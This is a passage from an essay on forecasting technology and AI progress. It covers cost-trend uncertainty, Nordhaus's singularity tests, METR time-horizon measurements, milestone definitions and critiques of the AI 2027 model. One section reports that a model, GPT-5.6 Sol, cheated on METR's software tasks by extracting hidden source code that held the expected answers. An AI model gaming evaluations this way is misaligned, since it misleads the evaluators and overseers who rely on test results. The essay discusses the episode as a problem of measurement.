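| Transistor price falls to a millionth | 27.6 years | 23.6 to 32.8 years |
| Solar module price halves | 6.9 years | 3.3 to 17.4 years |

The date when solar prices will halve is less certain than the date when the price of a transistor will fall by a factor of a million. The uncertainty depends on the size of the shocks relative to yearly progress. A typical shock equals about a year and a half of progress for solar modules and half a year for transistors. Across all 53 technologies, faster improvement tends to come with larger shocks, so a steep trend doesn't automatically give a precise date.

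These ranges are probably too narrow for a new technology. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which ones to drop. Adding production data hardly helps. *Wright's law* relates cost to the total number of units ever made, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that it forecasts only slightly better than a plain exponential in time. The two methods usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount.

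The range also assumes that the trend is exponential. The records include sudden changes of trend, so the tests reflect their effect, but only over twenty years. There are weak signs that trends bend away from an exponential in both directions. In forecasts of more than eleven years, progress tended to be slower than predicted, though few records are long enough to test this. Farmer and Lafond also cite studies in which computing improved faster than exponentially over longer spans, and suggest that an exponential may be a reasonable approximation only for about fifty years.

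### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

A forecaster who can't tell from the curve alone can ask what else would have to change before growth took off. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, does this for the American economy. In his model, businesses produce output with labour and "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves rapidly. Whether growth accelerates depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily businesses replace one input with the other when relative prices change. If it is above 1, cheaper computers take a growing share of costs, the economy comes to consist mostly of computers producing more computers, and growth accelerates. With an elasticity of 1.25 and computers that improve by 10% a year, growth in his simulation "goes off the charts after about 70 years."

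Nordhaus's singularity has no vertical asymptote, because the growth rate rises exponentially and output is therefore a double exponential. He has to choose a threshold instead, and defines the singularity as growth of more than 20% a year. A working-paper version of his study reports six tests, with most of the data ending between 2012 and 2015.

| If a singularity were approaching | What the American data showed | Result |
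|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rising | Peaked in the 1950s, about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing faster and faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Rising, but still small | Positive |
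| Hidden productivity gains appearing in other industries | No broad sign of them | Negative |

The last test addresses the complaint that official statistics miss much of what computers contribute. If they do, the missing gains should appear as unexplained productivity in the industries that use the computers. The data reject three of the six predictions and are ambiguous on a fourth, which *Failed Singularity Model*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, also counts as rejected.

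Nordhaus extends the trend in each of the two positive tests to the point where growth passes 20% a year in his simulation, which happens when capital receives about 80% of income. At the pace since 2000, capital would reach that share around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the same share. He concludes that the singularity is not near.

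The tests are better evidence than another fitted curve, because each examines a step that the explosion would need. The date of 2100 is weaker because it comes from extending a straight line. In his own model, capital's share climbs faster as growth picks up, so if the model is right, a straight line gives a date that is somewhat too late. Finding no acceleration by 2014 also doesn't rule out one that began afterwards, but the method is easy to repeat with newer figures.

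### A date to the millisecond

Cam Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) fits a hyperbola to five measures of AI progress and gives 18 July 2034 as the date of the singularity, with a countdown in milliseconds. The essay is partly a joke ("I am aware this is unhinged"), but it reports its method more openly than many serious forecasts do.

The five measures are scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models; the amount of text that a dollar buys from a model; the time between major releases; the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI over the previous twelve months; and the share of code that AI writes. For each one, Pedersen fits

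$$x(t) = \frac{k}{t_s - t} + c$$

where *t_s* is the date of the singularity, and *k* and *c* adjust the scale and the starting level.

When he fitted a single date to all five series together, the best fit was always the latest date in the search range. This happened because a hyperbola with a very distant asymptote is nearly a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the data best. He then fitted a date to each series separately. Only the count of papers had a best date inside the range, so the forecast rests on that series alone. He concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate, while human excitement about them is growing hyperbolically.

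His scales account for part of that contrast. He fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the amount of text a dollar buys, so that line represents exponential growth. Test scores can't exceed 100%, so they could not have followed a hyperbola for long.

The date itself comes from the choice of curve. Pedersen rejects exponentials because they never reach infinity, and he wanted a function that does. His test then compares a near asymptote with a distant one, which means comparing a hyperbola with a straight line. An exponential also curves upward, and it would pass the same test. Take a quantity that doubles every year, with the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in years 0 to 4. The hyperbola

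$$\frac{26.7}{5.33 - t} - 4$$

gives 1, 2.2, 4, 7.4 and 16, which is close enough to pass for the real thing in noisy data. It becomes infinite sixteen months after the last observation, when the quantity itself has reached only 40. If the forecaster waits four more years and fits the first, middle and last points again, the singularity moves from year 5.33 to year 8.53, so it is still just ahead. The count of papers may be hyperbolic, but a best date inside the search range shows only that it was curving upward.

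The milliseconds come from the computer, which can solve for *t_s* to any number of decimal places, but each observation in the series that determines the date is a count over twelve months. Pedersen's 95% range for the date assumes that the hyperbola is the right curve, as von Foerster's ±5.5 years did. After publication, a reader noticed that three of the test scores were wrong. Pedersen corrected them and reran the fit, and the date stayed the same to the millisecond because the test scores did not affect it.

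## How do forecasters define a milestone that can be checked?

A forecaster who can't tell which curve a technology is on can still predict when some quantity will pass a stated level. The prediction is checkable only if people who disagreed about it beforehand can agree afterwards whether it came true. So the forecaster has to decide what to measure, what level counts and why, how reliably a system must reach it, whether once is enough, who judges, and what to do if the measuring instrument fails.

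AI forecasters often use the time horizon, a measure introduced in 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a software task that would take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes several times faster than the person, so the horizon measures the task's difficulty rather than the model's running time.

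### How METR measures a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the model six attempts at each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally it fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

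where *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how sharply success falls off with length. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. This is the same shape as the S-curve of growth, but it runs downhill, and the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of task length instead of the date.

A model with an even chance of success at a given task length can still do much better on some tasks of that length than on others. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

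The horizon also depends on which tasks METR sets. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR times people who, like new hires, have no background in the project, so an employee who knows the code might need much less time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends at different levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

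The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the difference between tests and real work is large enough to make METR's famous chart misleading. His article *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research. He finds that AI systems manage tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. Estimates on METR's scale for the same success rate are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. METR's researchers had expected some gap, perhaps up to tenfold, because experts are quick in their own field. If a forecaster writes "a horizon of eight hours" without naming the tasks, the forecast could therefore be correct for tests but not for real work.

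Even among METR's own tasks, difficulty does not rise by the same amount with every tenfold increase in length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the speed-up in a chart of horizons could come from models passing through the range where difficulty barely rises.

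### When would a model reach a one-month horizon?

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. A forecaster who uses it as a milestone needs a reason that doesn't come from the growth curve. The reason could be, for example, that a month is the size of project a manager would hand to an engineer without checking in every day. The forecaster should also say that the month means working hours, because a calendar month has about 730 hours, which is 2.1 doublings more.

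METR extends its trend as an exponential. It found that an exponential fitted the data for models released between early 2019 and March 2025 far better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. Once forecasters have picked a doubling time, they can calculate the date with the crossing formula. METR (2026) gives a long-run doubling time of about seven months (207 days), compared with 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024.

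The table starts from Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and its 80% horizon was about three hours. The table's dates come from arithmetic on these figures, and METR does not endorse them.

| Doubling time | One month at 50% success | One month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days (since 2019) | March 2028 | July 2029 |
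| 131 days (since 2023) | June 2027 | May 2028 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | February 2027 | September 2027 |

In the first column, the choice of period alone moves the date by thirteen months. Using METR's older set of tasks would also move the earliest date in that column, to April 2027, because the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on that set instead of 89.

Another problem is that METR treats the human times as exact, though they contain errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, let those times vary and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, because every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 if METR's sample of people was systematically fast or slow by as much as individuals differ from one another. That error equals 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months at a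 four-month doubling time. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks. This bias remains untested and could distort the doubling time too.

### Half the time or four times in five?

The two date columns differ only in the success rate. The figure is three hours at 80% success and 16 hours at 50%, a difference of 2.4 doublings. Several recent estimates put the doubling time at four months, at which rate requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the date more than nine months later. The gap may be wider, because 16 hours is a minimum, or a little narrower, because Naam reads the 80% figure as four hours, which would make the gap eight months.

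Requiring a higher success rate can delay a milestone by years. If the 50% and 80% horizons are 16 hours and three hours, β in the formula is about 0.83 and the 99% horizon is under four minutes. That is eight doublings below the 50% horizon, so at the same pace a 99% milestone would arrive more than two and a half years after the 50% one. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to look like the others.

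Which success rate to use depends on the task. An even chance of success is useful when someone can check the answer quickly and try again, as with a program that either runs or crashes. It is nearly useless when a mistake is serious and hard to notice.

The chosen success rate can even change how fast progress appears to be. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own in October, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If the mix of tasks stayed comparable, the task length they could manage at those lower success rates more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true if the agents improved more on long tasks that they sometimes fail than on short ones that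 they usually complete.

### Once or sustained, and who decides?

A one-month horizon has to be reached only once, because later failures by other models do not undo it. A milestone defined by a pace needs a minimum duration, because the pace can slow again. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* compares Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours, with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later with a horizon of about twelve. Those two models alone give a doubling time of two months, but few forecasters would treat that as the new trend. Without a minimum duration, a single release like this could trigger a milestone such as "a doubling time below three months".

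Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold of this kind called "dramatic acceleration", which amounts to a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the company in the autumn of 2026 studying its pace, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold.

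The same evidence could be read differently, because twofold lies well inside the estimated range and the company could be on either side of it. The base period also matters. Progress was already faster after early 2024 than before, so doubling the recent pace is harder than doubling an older one. The answer may also depend on what caused the change. METR's central figure is 1.9 times, and its researchers guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the increase is divided proportionally, AI's own contribution would bring the pace to only about 1.7 times the earlier rate. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that extra spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up.

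Outsiders have little chance of resolving this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help competitors. That may well be true, but it means that only the company and a few invited reviewers have seen this evidence for a public milestone.

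An independent judge can also take years to confirm a result. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes a December 2024 survey in which more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, but formal validation could take several years. If the proof holds, the problem will have been solved in 2026, but nobody will have been able to score the forecasts until much later. In a well-written question, forecasters specify whether the date of the solution or the date of its validation counts.

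### What if the instrument fails?

METR warns that its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks don't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. With so few, one broken task can change the result substantially. METR has also measured human times for just five of its 31 long tasks and relies on estimates for the others.

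A worse failure occurred in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
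| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The lowest and highest estimates are 4.6 doublings apart, or about eighteen months of progress at a four-month doubling time. The upper end of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR's usual rule counts cheating as failure, so a forecast worded only as "according to METR's standard method" would have resolved at 11.3 hours, even though METR did not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

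Forecasters sometimes predict values that the available tests can't measure reliably. In early 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. About four fifths of the probability therefore lay above 15 hours, almost exactly the range that METR soon called unreliable. The forecast was precise and sensible when it was made, but METR's existing tasks alone could hardly have confirmed it, though they could have shown that 24 hours was too high.

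Forecasters can deal with this in advance by naming a substitute measure in the question. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Todd used Anthropic's internal version of the index in a similar way to estimate that the best available models could handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The conversion is reliable only if the old relationship continues beyond the longest tasks on which anyone has checked it.

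Another remedy is to improve the test. In November 2026 METR researchers published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. A forecaster who had bet on "METR's time horizon" in 2025 would now need a rule for which version of the test to use.

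### Five milestones, five dates

Several well-known dates for advanced AI refer to milestones that differ in almost all of these choices. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two long-running questions. For "weakly general AI", a single system has to pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, score as well as a good student on the SAT mathematics section, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. For the "first general AI system", it has to pass a two-hour Turing test against questioners trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car with robotic hands, and do very well on tests of general knowledge and programming.

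The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction. Its question on artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, defined as a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has described this as a system that can deliver larger research projects on its own.

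| Milestone | Who judges | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Metaculus, from published criteria | August 2028 (July 2026 forecast) |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Metaculus, from published criteria | October 2032 (July 2026 forecast) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | A majority of the panel | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if before 2100 |
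| OpenAI, automated AI researcher | OpenAI | March 2028 (a goal) |
| Anthropic, sustained twofold acceleration | Anthropic | Perhaps already reached |

In the third row, the experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median chance of that was 80%. Someone who held both views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, half of the 80%, and would think it more likely than not only by some later date.

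A milestone's detailed conditions can matter as much as its difficulty. The SAT requirement in the first Metaculus question allows fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data. A modern model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than that, so it could do all the mathematics and still fail to qualify. The second question may resolve too late for anyone interested in office work, because a system could transform that work years before a robot builds the car.

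OpenAI's milestone is the hardest of the five to check, because "larger research projects" specifies neither a length nor a success rate, and the company will decide when it has succeeded. It already judged its own success once, in September 2026, when it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, so the claim is compatible with agents completing only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided a month later. But a reader who imagined an intern working alone for three days would have expected a higher success rate.

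Forecast dates can differ because of the milestone or the expected speed of progress, and comparing dates from different questions mixes these two causes. The Metaculus questions come close to isolating the effect of the milestone, because similar numbers of people, about 1,800 and 1,900, forecast on the same site. Most of the four-year difference between them therefore probably reflects the definitions. The eighteen years between Metaculus's general AI system and the experts' AGI are much harder to interpret, because the forecasters differ as well as the definitions. The institute's definition requires no robot but does require excellence in every non-physical occupation.

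Forecasters can isolate a disagreement about speed only if they answer the same question. The institute's panel did this when it forecast METR's 80% horizon for the end of 2026. Most expected three hours, while Todd predicted six, a difference of exactly one doubling. A model already reached three hours in April, which counts against the lower forecast.

Naam's dispute with METR's chart concerns both what is measured and how fast it grows. He accepts that the chart may be right about the test, so the 33-fold gap between the test and OpenAI's real work is partly a difference in what people measure. If both horizons doubled every four months, the horizon on real work would reach each level about 20 months after the horizon on the test. But he also argues that the horizon on real work is growing more slowly. If so, the delay gets longer with every doubling, and a fixed correction would not work.

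The word "timelines" is also ambiguous in conversation. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists several events that people use it to date, including the first system with some capability, the point when AI takes over AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives separate dates for automating AI research and automating all white-collar work. Two people who both say "2028" may be predicting different events.

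### Infinities that come from the measure

Forecasters can also define a quantity that becomes infinite without anything remarkable happening. Ord gives the example of the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe how reliable a machine is. If a machine gets a share *p* of its tasks right, it completes on average one failure in every

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

tasks. That is one in 10 at 90% reliability and one in 1,000 at 99.9%.

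Suppose a machine fails at 10% of its tasks, and engineers cut that by one percentage point a month. After *t* months the average number of tasks per failure is

$$\frac{1}{0.10 - 0.01t} = \frac{100}{10 - t}$$

which is a hyperbola with a vertical asymptote at ten months. It stands at 10 to begin with, 100 after nine months and 1,000 after 9.9. On the date of the singularity the machine stops making mistakes. A month earlier it was making one in a hundred, and the engineers' progress was a straight line throughout.

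Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his coordinates. The infinity at the centre of the black hole remains in any coordinates. Forecasters can similarly test a forecast by measuring the same progress on another reasonable scale. Taking a logarithm leaves the asymptote in place, but replacing time between failures with the percentage of correct answers removes it, because that percentage only rises to 100.

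METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like a time between failures. Ord says that an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark, however long they are. This follows if β stays fixed while *h* grows, since the fitted chance of success then approaches 100% for every task. But an infinite 50% horizon does not by definition require perfect reliability. A system that completed 60% of tasks at every length would have an infinite 50% horizon, because its success rate would never drop to 50%, and it would have no 80% horizon.

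In practice METR could never record an infinite horizon, because people would have to complete endlessly long tasks for comparison. Even if METR could record one, the result would apply only to the skills that the tasks test. Ord mentions that a system with an infinite horizon might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job or from few examples. Another system might also solve much harder problems of the same kind with far less computing power.

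An infinite horizon would matter to anyone who pays for software, but it would not imply an intelligence explosion. The horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, not how fast it works. A model that never fails at a year-long project may still take weeks to train its successor, and Ord's condition for a real singularity is that the time each round of training takes shrinks towards zero.

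## What does a date mean when the forecasting model has an infinity built in?

*AI 2027*, one of the best-known AI forecasts, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 alongside a forecasting model. The group gave about 45% of the model's weight to a curve with a vertical asymptote, a date at which the time horizon becomes infinite.

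The forecasters wanted to know when a company would build a "superhuman coder", not when the curve would reach its asymptote. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* describes a superhuman coder as a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. To place this milestone on a curve, each forecaster chose the 80% time horizon that such a system would have. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half, and Eli Lifland chose ten years. Both horizons are finite, so the infinity matters only because it shapes the curve on the way up.

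### Doublings that get shorter

The model started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025. In its exponential option the doubling time stays the same. In its superexponential option each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *D*, then *n* doublings take

$$D\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = 10D\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* approaches zero, so the infinite series of doublings takes a total of 10*D*. In the table, the first doubling takes four months.

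| Doublings | Growth in the horizon | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about a thousandfold | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20 | about a millionfold | 80 months | 35 months |
| 30 | about a billionfold | 120 months | 38 months |
| All | infinite | never | 40 months |

The forecasters gave no equation for this curve, but titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked one out. With a starting horizon *H*₀, it comes to

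$$H(t) = \frac{H_0}{\left(1 - \dfrac{t}{10D}\right)^{6.6}}$$

which is a hyperbola with its asymptote at 10*D*. The model's central value for *D* was 4.5 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. If you put 2030 into the formula, you get a complex number.

Jurkovic's threshold is about ten doublings above 15 minutes of work, and Lifland's is about sixteen. The exponential reaches them 45 and 73 months after the start, while the hyperbola reaches them after 29 and 37 months. The two men disagreed eightyfold about the skill required, but their dates on the hyperbola are less than eight months apart.

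The choice of curve also determined much of the forecast's probability. The forecasters gave *D* an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the infinity 25 to 90 months away. About 40% of the model's weight was therefore on curves that become infinite within seven and a half years, and those curves pass any horizon a superhuman coder might need before then.

The model also assumed that AI was already speeding up research by about 10% and would speed it up more as it improved, so each calendar day counted for more progress than the one before. This "intermediate speedup" applied to every option, so even the one called exponential grew faster than exponentially.

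### What titotal objected to

titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist, who published the critique in June 2025 after reading the model's code. Its main complaint is that countless curves are superexponential, and the forecasters had given little reason for choosing this one.

The forecasters had offered four arguments. The first was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument. The second was the unusually fast progress of 2024 and 2025, which could equally have been a one-off gain or the start of a steeper exponential. The third was that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks should take less new skill than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, partly because language models learn from examples and there are far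 more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones. The fourth was that a superhuman system ought to have an infinite horizon, but the forecasters had written that this might never happen.

titotal also pointed out that the starting horizon does not appear in 10*D*. A model that begins at a nanosecond reaches infinity on the same day as one that begins at 15 minutes. A Reddit user had tried something similar on the full model, cutting the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder stayed in 2026, and the median moved only to 2035.

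When run backwards, the model also gave an implausible research speed for 2022 of about 0.6, where 1 was supposed to mean research without AI. Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024. With the speedups included, the superexponential curve did not fit METR's measurements of past models.

Some of the critique was about differences between the write-up and the code. The group's preferred method started with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The write-up showed a logistic curve fitted to past scores, but the code did not use it. Instead, each forecaster entered a date range, which Lifland said the fit had informed. titotal at first claimed that the write-up left these ranges out, then found them in a table and apologised. In the caption of a widely shared graph, each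 doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the model had not produced the graph.

To show how little METR's data constrained the answer, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend as fitting it, but endorsed none of them.

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential, with speedups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
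| Exponential at the 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| A gentler superexponential | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of ten hours | never | never |

Enough time has passed to rule out the top two rows, at least on METR's tasks. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon in April 2026 was about three hours, while a month and a half of work is about 250 hours.

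But the 10% rule without the speedups has done well. Starting from 15 minutes in February 2025, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, it gives 2.9 hours fourteen months later. A plain exponential that doubles every four months gives about the same figure, so the result can't settle which model is right. METR also changed its task set in between, so neither match deserves much weight. The record does suggest that the 2025 model overestimated how much AI would be helping its own developers by then.

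### The reply

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and answered at length some months later. The most consequential mistake was in the code for the speedups, which had to fill in the research speeds between 1.1 at the start and, in Lifland's version, 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The code raised the speed by equal ratios, which gives 3.06 at the halfway point and falls below 1 when run backwards. Lifland had meant to apply equal ratios only to the part of the speed above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5. That gives 1.87 at the halfway point and never falls below 1.

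Fixing this alone moved the median date nine months later. After the group addressed all the issues raised by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few small changes of its own, Lifland's median from the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project calls revisions of this size normal in a young field. If so, a reader in April 2025 should have allowed for a couple of years of error from the model's programming and construction, on top of the published spread of dates.

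The group also conceded that the graph was misleading and found a separate bug in it. It accepted that it should have checked how the model behaved when run backwards. But it did not change its position on the shape of the curve. Lifland now thinks 45% was too little weight to give superexponential growth.

His main argument concerns infinite horizons. METR's researchers had made it too, and the group had been unsure of it in April. If a general AI can do everything human experts can, with a success rate of at least 80%, its 80% horizon is infinite. If companies build such a system at some finite date, the horizon must become infinite by then.

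To make this plausible, Lifland imagines human programmers sped up a hundredfold, who could make a hundred attempts at a task in the time allowed for one. If each attempt had only a 2% chance of success, and they could tell when they had succeeded, they would finish the task about 87% of the time. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they aren't when people fail because nobody has the right idea, since the hundredth attempt then fails for the same reason as the first.

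Even if the argument is correct, it is very little help in predicting dates. It places the asymptote at the arrival of general AI, which is close to what the forecasters are trying to predict. It also doesn't establish when the curve starts to bend. Lifland accepts that growth could stay nearly exponential until shortly before the asymptote, although he expects the bend to show earlier.

His other argument does bear on timing. Long projects depend on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, and a system that gets better at these skills gets better at long projects of every kind. Going from a thousand-year horizon to two thousand years should therefore be easier than going from one minute to two. Lifland estimated this effect before checking what his numbers implied for the model. His guesses meant that each doubling gets about 7% easier between hours and weeks, but about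 30% easier between weeks and years. These guesses, which he calls weak evidence, suggest that a constant 10% is too high for short horizons and too low for long ones.

He also has an answer to the nanosecond problem. If doublings get easier as the horizon grows, a system with a much shorter horizon should have a much longer doubling time. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. Under the 10% rule, the doubling time at that horizon would be about sixteen years, and the horizon would take more than 160 years to become infinite.

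This deals with the absurd case, but a milder version of titotal's objection still applies. Forecasters measure today's horizon and today's doubling time separately. If METR had overstated every model's horizon by a factor of three, the measured doubling time would be the same, and the forecast horizon would still become infinite on the same date.

The two sides also disagree about whether anyone should use such a model. titotal wants strong evidence or strong theory before people base life decisions on a forecast, and recommends plans that can survive a wide range of outcomes. Lifland replies that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. For example, someone who decides to spend three years at law school is already betting that AI won't transform the profession too soon. Lifland thinks a flawed explicit model is better than an unstated guess.

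### A parameter for the shape

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its old model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when coding will be fully automated and when AI will reach superintelligence, meaning it is much better than the best humans at virtually all mental work. The new model keeps the assumption that each doubling is shorter than the last, but measures the length of a doubling in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the software running on it.

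Suppose the first doubling of the horizon takes τ tenfold increases in effective compute, the second takes *d*τ, the third *d*²τ, and so on. If *d* is below 1, each doubling is easier than the last, and the horizon becomes infinite after a finite number of tenfold increases, τ/(1 − *d*). If *d* is 1, growth is exponential. If *d* is above 1, each doubling is harder than the last.

The group's central value was 0.92. The next table shows what that value implies if effective compute grows steadily and the first doubling takes six months, roughly what the group then expected.

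| Doublings | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.92 | *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 months | 42 months | 60 months |
| 20 | 53 months | 61 months | 120 months |
| All | 60 months | 75 months | never |

Setting *d* to 1 removes the infinity and nearly doubles the wait for the twentieth doubling. The model still gives a date, because the automation of coding corresponds to a finite horizon. The waits are shorter in the full model, because AI helps to raise effective compute, a feedback that operates whatever the value of *d*.

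The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. The group says a significant part of that shift came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated. The change from 0.9 to 0.92 can account for little of it. In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecasts had become only slightly earlier.

### The update of 10 November 2026

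Less than three months later, the forecasts moved by years, mainly because of METR's study of the pace of progress at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI alone had raised that pace to 1.7 times its historical level. Making each employee 1.7 times as productive would have a smaller effect, because research also depends on computing power. By their estimate, AI's contribution was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

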